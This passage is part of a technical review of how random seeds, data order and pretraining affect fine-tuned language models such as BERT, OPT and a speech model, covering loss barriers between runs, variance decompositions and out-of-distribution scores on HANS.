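The MNLI result is the strongest. All 12 models in the smaller cluster score below about 16% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. On QQP, the clusters differ by only about one point on the challenge set. That is 2.4 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so the difference is probably real, but it is too small to suggest two different strategies.

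On CoLA, a single disconnected model accounted for all the substantial gaps, and it was also the best of the 48 on out-of-distribution sentences. If the two facts were unrelated, the chance of that model also being the best would be one in 48, but one model is still weak evidence.

Juneja and colleagues call the larger MNLI cluster "generalizing", although its models average 30% where guessing gives 50%. These models have their own heuristic, the constituent heuristic, and tend to do worse than the smaller cluster on non-entailed constituent pairs, such as "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept". Applying this heuristic requires recognizing which words form a grammatical unit, so the paper describes the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The second label doesn't fit perfectly. A pure bag-of-words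 rule would also answer "entailment" on every constituent pair, since all the words overlap, and would score zero on the non-entailed ones. The models in the smaller cluster must therefore use something else as well, perhaps the presence of words like "if".

### Sharpness and later training

A possible objection is that the worse models simply sit in narrower minima, where any movement raises the loss. Juneja and colleagues checked this with a standard measure of sharpness, the largest relative increase in loss within a tiny box around the weights:

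$$\frac{\max_{\delta} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}\times 100, \qquad |\delta_i|\le 10^{-5}\,(|\theta_i|+1)$$

Sharpness was a poor predictor of accuracy on the overlap pairs. A model's position relative to the two cluster centers predicted it far better. Convexity gaps computed on the training loss also worked, so a developer could use them to sort models into groups without extra test data, but would still need a challenge set to find out how each group behaves.

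To test whether the models in the smaller cluster just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues grouped the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted from the smaller cluster toward the larger one, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. They conclude that basins trap training runs. The observations fit that conclusion, but the training recipe also shrinks the step size toward zero, which would make any model settle. A better test would be to resume training the models in the smaller cluster at the full step size and check whether they stay there.

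### How much of the spread the clusters explain

It would be easy to conclude that the spread on HANS comes from runs landing in one of two basins. The published figures don't support that. With clusters of 88 and 12 models and means of 30.1% and 9.6%, the variance between clusters is

$$0.88 \times 0.12 \times (30.1-9.6)^2 \approx 44.$$

The standard deviations within the clusters are 11.0 and 3.3 points, which gives a variance within clusters of

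$$0.88 \times 11.0^2 + 0.12 \times 3.3^2 \approx 108.$$

The total variance is 152, which gives a standard deviation of 12.3 points and agrees with the 12 points that McCoy, Min and Linzen reported. Cluster membership therefore accounts for about 29% of the variance. The other 71% is variation among models in the same cluster, almost all of it in the larger one. If scores in the larger cluster are normally distributed, eight or nine of its 88 models also score below 16%.

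A model's exact position predicts its accuracy on the overlap pairs better than cluster membership alone. Juneja and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between position and accuracy when they used 256 examples per line, and a stronger one with 512, so position accounts for at least 42% of the variance. They note that the relationship is continuous, with models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behaving a little more like those on the other side.

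Two further experiments in their paper suggest that clusters and spread are less closely linked. In one, they trained the classifier head alone before training the rest of the network. This removed most of the large gaps and the clear clusters, but the distribution of scores on the overlap pairs shifted only slightly. In the other, they replaced BERT with RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models had gaps between them about as large as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters.

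The clusters also differ on ordinary data. On MNLI, the cluster means differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster in ordinary accuracy, but by only 1.9 on the overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues nevertheless argue that cluster membership predicts out-of-distribution behavior better than it predicts ordinary accuracy, because the best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the overlap pairs and only 1.0 below it on MNLI. That argument depends on a single model. On QQP, ordinary performance separates the clusters much more clearly than the challenge set does (7.0 standard deviations against 2.4), and they concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture what distinguishes the clusters. These comparisons somewhat favor ordinary performance, because the clusters are based on losses on the same validation set used to measure it.

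The distance between models' weights could also explain the clusters. Models in different clusters are farther apart, and distance predicted accuracy on the overlap pairs about as well as the convexity gap did. In the extreme case, all the models would lie around the rim of one symmetrical hill, and the height of the barrier between any two would depend only on how far apart they were. Juneja and colleagues found that distance rises more steeply with the convexity gap within clusters than between them, which is evidence against the extreme case but doesn't rule out weaker versions.

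### Where in the network the groups differ

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, asked which layers distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERT models on the overlap pairs and stitched two models together at a time, feeding the output of the first $l$ layers of one into the remaining layers of the other. If the second model can use the first one's intermediate output, the stitched model should keep its accuracy on MNLI.

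Stitching in the early layers barely reduced accuracy for any pair. When more than nine of BERT-base's 12 layers came from the first model, accuracy dropped significantly for pairs with one good and one bad model, but barely dropped for pairs from the same group. Within a group, the last layers of one run could work with the output of another, even though their classifier heads had started from different random values.

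The comparison within groups makes this result convincing. If late stitching were harder only because fine-tuning changes the later layers more than the early ones in every run, it would also have been harder for pairs from the same group.

Brown and colleagues also compared the models' intermediate outputs with centered kernel alignment (CKA). For the centered outputs $X$ and $Y$ of two models on the same inputs, it is

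$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Higher values mean more similar outputs. CKA also distinguished the groups only in the later layers. The paper's text describes the values between groups as higher than those within groups, which would mean that a good and a bad model resemble each other more than two good ones do. The stitching results suggest that the sentence has the direction backwards.

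They interpret the results as showing that all the runs build similar useful features early on and that the final layers determine whether a run relies on word overlap or on syntax. The evidence for where the runs differ is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because neither method identifies what the late layers compute. They also describe grouping the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to grouping them by basin. That may be nearly true for the ten best and ten worst models, but not for all 100, because scores vary widely within the larger cluster.

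### Many equally attractive minima?

McCoy, Min and Linzen were right that successful runs can end up on opposite sides of a barrier, but the rest of their conjecture is less well supported.

The runs do not seem to end in isolated minima. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss between a model that generalized well and one that generalized poorly. Loss would rise along any path out of a strict local minimum. Loss on the overlap pairs got worse along these paths, so the connected region of low MNLI loss contains many models that generalize poorly, yet training somehow reaches better ones.

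A run may still be unable to travel along such a path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that "entropic barriers" effectively confine training to parts of the low-loss region. On this view, the random noise in training pushes runs toward flatter regions, so higher curvature can hold a run back even where the loss is level. In its experiments on image classifiers, copies that separated late in training had little loss barrier between them, but the curvature still varied along the line connecting them. If the same is true of BERT, runs could behave as if they were in separate minima even when they are not.

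The evidence for many minima is also weak. The clustering found two groups on MNLI and QQP, and one group plus an outlier on CoLA. It could have missed rare basins, since a sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including none from a basin that 1% of runs reach. But the variation within the larger MNLI cluster looks gradual rather than divided into further basins.

Fine-tuning runs are less likely to end in the smaller of the two MNLI basins. It contained 12 of 100 runs, which suggests a true rate between 6% and 20%, and its models are half a percentage point less accurate on MNLI itself. The basins are better described as one broad region in which behavior varies continuously and a smaller region in which nearly every model follows the overlap heuristic.

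### Later models and LoRA

All of this evidence concerns BERT-sized classifiers from 2022 and 2023. Several recent papers measure barriers between differently seeded LoRA or decoder models (decoder models generate text one token at a time, as chat models do). A search in October 2026 found no study that tests whether these barriers are related to the models' out-of-distribution behavior.

In the most relevant study, *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a model, added a small amount of noise to the weights of one, and trained both with identical data order and deterministic arithmetic, so any barrier between the trained copies must come from that noise. They fine-tuned a re-creation of BERT on five tasks and OLMo-1B, an open decoder model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. In both models, larger and earlier noise produced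 higher barriers in the training loss.

Longer pretraining did not always improve stability. On two of the BERT tasks, the fully pretrained model produced higher barriers than earlier checkpoints did, and longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo. This complicates Juneja and colleagues' suggestion that RoBERTa's longer pretraining might explain its lack of clusters. Kwok and colleagues also found little or no correlation between weight distance and barrier height in fine-tuned language models, which is further evidence against relying on distance alone.

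Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, found barriers between independent LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder model with about seven billion weights, on several question-answering tasks. Curved paths between the same runs lowered the barriers, much as they had for BERT. However, the paper interpolates the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ separately instead of the weight changes $BA$ that they produce. Halfway between two runs, the layer then receives the change

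$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1),$$

and the last two terms combine matrices that were never trained together. An extreme case shows the problem. If $A_2 = -A_1$ and $B_2 = -B_1$, the two models are identical, because the minus signs cancel in the product. Yet the average of the matrices is zero, so the midpoint is the original model without any fine-tuning. A barrier measured in this way does not prove that two LoRA runs learned different things. Interpolating the products would avoid the problem. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) also interpolates adapter parameters between LoRA runs with different seeds, but reports the results for image classification.

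Other comparisons vary something besides the seed. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA versions of small Qwen 3.5 models on five domains, such as mathematics and code. The average barrier grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the optimal number of steps. They call this moderate and suggest that LoRA's low rank keeps the models in the pretrained basin. But a barrier of 0.35 isn't negligible. If the loss uses natural logarithms, an increase of that size lowers the probability of the correct token by about 30% on average. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between models trained with two different optimization methods, but it measured accuracy at only three points between them.

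Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" in a different sense, for the region around a single model in which random changes to the weights barely affect performance. They find that this region expands as models get larger. This is weak evidence about whether models trained from two seeds are connected, because the line between two trained models is not a random direction.

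The clearest recent barrier between seeds was found in projectors, small modules that convert an image model's output into input for a language model. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two projectors trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each scored about 80 on a captioning measure, but a projector with the average of their weights scored 0.7. Two projectors with the same starting weights and different training data had no such barrier. There was only one pair of each kind. Fine-tuned language models also may not behave the same way, because they start from pretrained weights that can keep runs near the same solution, and projectors don't.

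## Experiments that separate initialization from data order

Most of the runs described so far differed in both the starting weights of the classifier head and the data order, so the spread in their results can't be attributed to either one alone. To separate the two effects, researchers use a crossed design, in which they train a model for every combination of several initializations and several data orders.

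### Splitting the variance

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of the run with initialization $i$ and data order $j$. Any such score splits into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all runs, $a_i$ is initialization $i$'s average minus $\mu$, and $b_j$ is the same for data order $j$. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is the remainder, the effect of combining that particular initialization and data order. In a complete grid, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

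The accuracies in this example are invented.

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Initialization B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 15% | 45% | 30% |

Initialization B is 10 points above the overall average and data order 2 is 15 points above it. If the two effects were additive, B with order 2 would score 55%. It scores 60%, so the interaction in that cell is 5 points. The interaction in every other cell is also 5 points, up or down. The variances are $10^2 = 100$ for initialization, $15^2 = 225$ for data order and $5^2 = 25$ for the interaction. Initialization accounts for 29% of the total of 350, data order for 64% and the interaction for 7%.

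The interaction can also account for all of the variation. Suppose initialization A scored 20% with data order 1 and 60% with data order 2, and B scored 60% and 20%. Each initialization and each data order would then average 40%, so neither factor would have any effect on average. But a researcher who used only data order 1 would see a 40-point difference between the initializations and conclude that initialization was decisive. Experiments that vary one factor and hold the other at a single value can lead to this mistake.

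Studies that use one seed for both initialization and data order cover only the diagonal of the grid. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) describes this practice as common. In a full grid with one run per cell, the measured interaction includes any noise that neither seed controls, such as hardware nondeterminism. Only repeated runs in the same cell can separate the interaction from this noise.

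### A grid of 2,100 runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) applied the crossed design to BERT-large on four binary classification tasks. On MRPC (paraphrases), RTE (inference) and CoLA (acceptability), they combined 25 initializations with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. On SST, a larger set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, they used 15 of each. The initialization seed controlled only the 2,048 weights of the classifier head, or 0.0006% of the model.

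For each seed, Dodge and colleagues computed the standard deviation over the runs that shared it, then averaged these figures. On MRPC, the standard deviation was 0.061 overall, 0.058 among runs with the same initialization, and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. The other tasks look similar, and they conclude that initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variation.

That is fair, but the same figures imply that neither factor explains much of the variance by itself. Fixing the initialization removes the variance of $a$, so initialization accounts for about $1 - (0.058/0.061)^2$, or 10%, of the variance on MRPC. The table gives the shares calculated this way.

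| Task | Runs | Standard deviation of score | Initialization | Data order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 625 | 0.061 | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| RTE | 625 | 0.069 | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| CoLA | 625 | 0.101 | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| SST | 225 | 0.0028 | 0% | 27% | 73% |

These figures are rough because the inputs were rounded, and they probably overstate the shares due to initialization and data order. Averaging standard deviations instead of variances understates the remaining variance, and chance differences between averages of 25 runs can inflate each factor's share by as much as 4 percentage points. Most of the variance therefore comes from particular combinations of initialization and data order, or from noise that neither seed controls.

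Failed runs probably explain much of the remainder on the three small datasets. These runs score about 0.53 on RTE and zero on CoLA, and a few of them account for most of the variance, so the grid mostly measures what makes training fail. On SST, the standard deviation is about two and a half of the 873 validation sentences, so there is little variation to explain.

Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others. On every task, the best and worst initializations differed with a p-value below 0.05, and so did the best and worst data orders. But they picked the best and worst after seeing the results. If 25 seeds were all equally good, the best and worst averages would still typically differ with a p-value of around 0.01. Only three of the eight results are clearly stronger than that: initialization on MRPC and RTE, and data order on SST. This pattern fits their suggestion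 that data order matters more on a larger dataset, where training makes more updates and moves further from the starting weights.

Their most surprising result is that one initialization, seed 12, did well on all four tasks. They could reuse it because the tasks all need a head of the same shape. It had the best average on CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, the chance of any seed getting those four ranks, in any order, would be below 1%. So some starting heads seem to be better in general, perhaps because they make failure less likely.

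*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) also finds that the two factors have effects of similar size. On two-class datasets, the average importance score was 0.25 for data order and 0.19 for initialization, where a negative score means a factor doesn't matter. Both became less important for fine-tuning as the number of classes grew.

These experiments do not show which factor produces the spread on HANS. Dodge and colleagues measured scores only on validation data from the training distribution, and Jordan's 1,000 runs showed that differences between seeds on such data can have quite different causes from differences on other data. The missing experiment would not require much compute by the standards of this field. Fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI with every combination of ten initializations and ten data orders would take 100 runs, as many as McCoy, Min and Linzen trained.

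### Pretraining seeds above fine-tuning seeds

Every run in that grid started from the same pretrained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task. In this nested design, comparing pairs of runs from the same pretrained model with pairs from different ones shows how much variation the pretraining seed adds.

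On MNLI, two runs from the same pretrained model disagreed on 6.4% of the examples, and two runs from different pretrained models disagreed on 9.9%. On the non-entailed pairs in HANS, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. In both cases, changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed raised disagreement by 55%. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that the absolute increase was larger on HANS, at 6.4 percentage points compared with 3.5 on MNLI.

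These figures also let us split the variance between pretraining and fine-tuning. If runs answer a two-label question correctly with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of the answer. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for 11.7/18.1, or about 65%, of the variance in individual HANS answers. The other 35% comes from the pretraining seed, so a researcher who fine-tunes a single public checkpoint many times will miss it.

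The split could be different for overall accuracy, because answers that change together affect it more. Sellam and colleagues report that accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Fine-tuning alone could produce much of that range. In the 100 runs from a single pretrained model, accuracy on the lexical overlap category had a standard deviation of 12 points. That category is one of three in the average, so it contributes about 4 points to the average's standard deviation, enough for a range of roughly 20 points over 100 runs.

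The pretraining seed mattered far more in their study of gender bias. They trained small networks on top of each BERT to decide which person a pronoun refers to, then measured how strongly the errors correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds, but this correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Averages over five runs had a standard deviation of 0.11 when the runs were grouped by pretraining seed, but only 0.05 when they were grouped at random. These figures imply that nearly all of the variance came from pretraining. BERT stayed frozen, so the later seed could change only the small network on top and would be expected to contribute less.

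In MultiBERTs, each pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the order of the pretraining text, so comparing the models can't separate the effects of the two. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) have since pretrained models that share either the initial weights or the text order with an earlier run, but not both.

### The influence of the last batches

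The clearest evidence that data order matters comes from research on fairness. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured unfairness mainly by average odds, the average gap between women and men in true and false positive rates. They trained 50 networks with the same data order and different initializations, and 50 with the same initialization and different data orders.

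They then tracked the fairness score over 200 passes through the data. The scores of networks with the same data order rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94, while the correlation for networks with the same initialization was 0.04. After a hundred passes, the starting weights had almost no effect on fairness. The difference in correlation also appeared on two other datasets and with other training settings, though heavy dropout reduced it a little.

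A further experiment suggests that data order has this effect mostly through the last batches of training, rather than by sending networks down different paths early on. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 trained checkpoints with different histories and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. Their fairness scores converged within a single pass through the data. The spread of scores over the later passes of one run also closely matched the spread over 200 separate runs.

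They trace this sensitivity to groups with few training examples. Women with high incomes were the rarest group in the data, and predictions for them changed most often between passes. MNLI examples that contradict the overlap heuristic are much rarer still, so BERT could conceivably show a similar effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) studied a speech model whose runs all started from identical weights. Without dropout, 78% of the seed spread in their main fairness measure remained, which is at least consistent with a large role for data order.

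This result may not apply directly to fine-tuned BERT. Ganesh and colleagues trained small networks from scratch for 300 passes over the data, whereas BERT starts from pretrained weights and is fine-tuned for three. The BERT recipe also shrinks the step size toward zero, so the last batches barely change the model. Finally, the fairness test data came from the training distribution, so the experiment measured the network's behavior on rare groups rather than on unfamiliar inputs.

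### When runs part

Splitting a run partway through shows more directly when the outcome becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) do this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, using a method they call instability analysis. They train a network for $k$ steps, make two copies, and train both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the training images. They then move in a straight line from one final network's weights to the other's and check for a barrier, meaning a rise in error along the line. If the error rises by less than two percentage points, they call the network stable at step $k$. Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows when in training the copies start to end in the same linearly connected region.

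All but the smallest of the image classifiers were unstable at the start. When copies separated at step zero, the barrier between them was so high that the blended network did no better than guessing. Two networks for small images became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training, and two ImageNet networks after 16% and 20%.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two smaller networks by training every pair of copies for the full length, with the step size reset to its initial schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the pattern came from the state of the network at step $k$.

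In this method, the noise continues after the split. Kwok and colleagues replace this noise with a single small change to one copy's weights, so their experiments show how much training magnifies the change.

In an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier by the end of training. The same kind of change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. At the start, the direction of the change hardly mattered. A random change to all the weights and an extra gradient step on one batch both led to high barriers. Slower warm-up of the step size and larger batches made the network more stable, but no tested combination removed the initial instability.

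Fine-tuning is far less sensitive to perturbations than training from scratch, because the pretrained weights constrain where training goes. Earlier perturbations still had larger effects than later ones in BERT and OLMo. For BERT, Kwok and colleagues used several intermediate checkpoints that Sellam and colleagues had released. The fully pretrained checkpoint was less stable than the earlier ones on two tasks, RTE and QNLI, the second of which tests whether a sentence answers a question. It also had lower test accuracy on both tasks, and Kwok and colleagues speculate that very long pretraining makes a model brittle.

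Both methods test for barriers, but two models with no barrier between them can still behave differently, so neither method shows that a run's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is also settled early. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them differed in their internal outputs. Among the 100 BERT models, about 71% of the variance on the overlap pairs lay within clusters of connected models, so a run's cluster could be settled before most of the variation in its HANS score was.

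### Early push or continued noise

A common explanation for seed effects is that gradient noise determines which of several solutions with the same training loss a run reaches. Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient on a small batch and the gradient on the whole dataset. It could affect the outcome through two different mechanisms. Noise in the first steps could push a run toward one solution, after which later noise would have little effect on its course. Or noise could keep changing the run's course throughout training, so that its final behavior depends on much later batches.

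A simplified calculation shows when each would happen. Take two runs of plain gradient descent and follow the difference $\delta$ between them along one direction in weight space, with constant curvature $h$ and step size $\eta$. If $\xi_t$ is the difference between their gradient noise at step $t$, then

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

Noise that enters at one step is multiplied by $(1-\eta h)^m$ after $m$ further steps. If the loss curves upward with $\eta h = 0.01$, less than 1% of the noise is left after 500 steps, so only recent batches matter. If the loss curves downward equally strongly, the noise grows about 145-fold over the same 500 steps, so the earliest steps matter most. If the loss is flat, the factor is 1 and the noise stays the same size.

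The flat case fits underspecification most naturally, since it describes changes that don't affect the training loss. Each step's contribution to the variance then depends only on the step's size. If the step size falls linearly to zero, as is common in BERT fine-tuning, the first half of training contributes seven-eighths of the variance. Early batches would therefore matter more than late ones even without amplification, but no single point in training would determine the result. Real loss surfaces are more complicated. Constant downward curvature would make both the distance between copies and the barrier grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither did in their image classifiers.

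The evidence from BERT is mixed. Early perturbations produce higher barriers than late ones. On the three small datasets, Dodge and colleagues could largely predict a run's final rank from its score partway through the first epoch, probably because failed runs show up early. On SST, where scores varied much less, the ranking became predictable only after two of the three epochs. Noise that continues throughout training would explain the fluctuations in HANS accuracy that Zhou, Nie and colleagues saw during training, but those fluctuations account for little of the spread between their runs.

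Most seed studies can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because a new data-order seed changes the batches throughout training. Crossing data-order seeds with initialization seeds doesn't solve this, because a large effect of data order would still fit either mechanism. A large effect of initialization would favor an early push, since initialization acts only at the start.

Instability analysis could show whether an early push or continued noise decides the outcome if researchers tested the copied models on HANS as well as looking for barriers between them. They would fine-tune BERT on MNLI, copy it after perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of its roughly 37,000 steps, and train many copies from each point with new data orders. Copies made after 1,000 steps should score almost alike on swapped pairs if an early push decides the outcome, but should still vary widely if continued noise does. Researchers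 could then give each copy in a second set one small push and train them all on identical batches, which would show how much of the spread a single early disturbance can produce.

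## Repeated training of later and larger language models

Models released since BERT are far larger and were trained on much more text, so they may be more strongly biased toward the intended solution when fine-tuning begins, and the seed might then matter less. Testing this requires repeated runs, which take more compute as models grow, so most of the evidence on larger models comes from a handful of runs per model.

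### A speech model with identical starting weights

The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment fine-tunes Granite-Speech-2B, a model that transcribes speech. An encoder processes the audio, a small projector converts the result into input for a language model with about two billion weights, and the language model writes the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues trained only the projector and LoRA matrices in the language model, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. The six runs had different seeds but started from the same released projector and LoRA weights, so they could differ only in data order, dropout masks and hardware noise.

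The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The six runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

Comparing those two figures directly overstates the contrast, because a model that makes few mistakes on audiobooks has little room for its error rate to vary. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean error rate gives 1.1% on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on the harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains some of the increase, but relative to the mean error rate, the runs still varied about four times as much on Common Voice as on the harder audiobooks.

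Of the six runs, the one with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so choosing a run by its LibriSpeech score would have selected the worst one for Common Voice. This doesn't establish a trade-off between the two tests, because even if the rankings were unrelated, the best of six runs on one test would be the worst on the other one time in six.

Ginjala and colleagues focused mainly on fairness. Their main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups in another dataset, Fair-Speech, divided by the overall error rate. When they retrained four of the runs without dropout, most of the spread across seeds in this measure remained, as did 92% to 96% of the spread in three other measures. Data order is the obvious explanation for the remaining spread, but they did not force deterministic GPU operations, so hardware noise could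 also contribute.

A crossed experiment in the same paper makes hardware noise a less likely explanation. The experiment combined three seeds with three projector settings that compress the audio to different degrees. The seed accounted for 85% of the variance in the ethnicity measure, compression for 8%, and the interaction and noise for 6%. Hardware noise differs between runs with the same seed, so much of it would be counted in that 6%. If the variance were pure noise, the seed would account for only a quarter of it on average in a grid of nine runs.

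However, the choice of measure somewhat favored finding a large seed effect. Ginjala and colleagues had decided in advance to keep the ethnicity measure as their main measure only if the standard deviation due to the seed was at least 1.5 times that due to compression. Compression accounted for about 90% of the variance in gaps between genders and between age groups.

They also trained a version with eight billion weights, using three seeds. Its error rates varied by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice. Three runs tend to span a narrower range than six. If scores follow a normal curve, six runs would span about 4 points on Common Voice, roughly half the smaller model's range. The larger model may be more consistent, but three runs are too few to tell.

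More training data had a mixed effect. After the training set was extended to 960 hours with harder recordings, changing the seed altered the results more than compression did on only 6 of 30 combinations of speaker grouping and fairness measure, down from 23. The count could also have fallen because compression came to matter more. The number of runs needed to detect a given difference in one ethnicity measure fell from five to one, which is better evidence that the seed's effect shrank, because it implies that the measure's standard deviation across seeds fell by roughly half or more.

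Yet the variation between seeds had risen by 37% when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings. Training for three passes instead of one also increased the variation, by 20% on the main measure, without changing the error rate on LibriSpeech. The reduction at 960 hours may therefore be due more to the variety of the recordings than to their number. Ginjala and colleagues tested this with a more varied set of the same size, but six seeds were too few for a clear answer.

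Six runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The experiments cover one model family and only English. They are good evidence that large variation can persist in a modern pretrained model, but weaker evidence of how large it usually is.

### Model size and disagreement on single examples

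Two earlier studies compared several model sizes under the same conditions. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times on MNLI. They measured how often two runs differed on the same example from the MNLI development set.

| Model | Layers | Disagreement, same pretrained copy | Disagreement, different pretrained copies | Share of variance from pretraining |
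|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 32% |
| Small | 4 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 32% |
| Medium | 8 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 26% |
| Base | 12 | 8.5% | 10.6% | 19% |
| Large | 24 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 14% |

The last column follows from their estimates of the variance in individual answers. The larger models made fewer mistakes, about 16% for Large compared with 26% for Mini, but changing the fine-tuning seed altered more of their answers. Variation from pretraining fell by more than half, so total variation hardly changed with size, and fine-tuning came to account for most of it.

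Little of this variation showed in overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size. The variation also makes single runs a poor basis for comparing models. Two BERT-base runs with different fine-tuning seeds differ on more than 8% of the examples. In a comparison of single runs, BERT-base was right and BERT-large wrong on 4.5% of the examples, which is not enough to show that larger models do worse on those examples. Zhong and colleagues had to average over many runs to establish that BERT-large is worse than BERT-mini on at least 4% of the examples.

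How the variance splits between pretraining and fine-tuning depends on the training recipe. The MultiBERTs figures imply that pretraining accounts for about 35% of the variance in BERT-base's answers on MNLI, compared with 19% in this study. The trend with model size is more informative, because one team trained all the models in the same way. But the examples come from the training distribution, so the trend may not hold on a challenge set.

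Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, did use a challenge set, and much larger models. They fine-tuned seven OPT models, decoder models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, and tested them on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS. They used each model's existing output layer to predict the words "Yes" and "No", so they did not add a new classifier head with random weights.

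Larger models did better on average. After training on RTE, the smallest model scored about 50% on HANS, which is chance. The model with 13 billion weights averaged about 64%, and the one with 30 billion about 59%. Mosbach and colleagues trained each size ten times and describe the variance between runs as high at all sizes, but they report it mainly in plots, so an exact comparison across sizes is difficult.

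Their "data seed" also changed more than the seeds in other studies. It selected a different set of 16 training examples for each run, while all 100 BERT runs used the same training set. Some sets of 16 may be more informative than others. The same paper provides evidence of this from in-context learning, in which the examples go into the model's prompt and no weights change. With MNLI examples, the largest model generalized well to HANS in only four of ten trials, a result that training randomness can't explain.

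The fine-tuned models sometimes changed strategy during training. Mosbach and colleagues followed three runs of the 13-billion-weight model on 128 examples, and in some of them accuracy on HANS shifted dramatically after 75 steps, about halfway through. Choosing the checkpoint that did best on HANS raised the 30-billion-weight model's average HANS accuracy after RTE training from about 59% to 67%, but the higher figure is optimistic because they selected the checkpoint using the test set. The study provides clearer evidence that larger models generalize better on average than that they generalize more consistently.

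### Small models that learn one rule or another

The BERT scores on HANS varied continuously, with no clear division between runs that had learned syntax and runs that had not. Runs of some small models trained from scratch do divide that way. Training small models from scratch differs from fine-tuning a pretrained model, but it lets researchers do many more runs and control exactly what the training data contain.

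In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small decoder models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", two rules give the correct question, which moves "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

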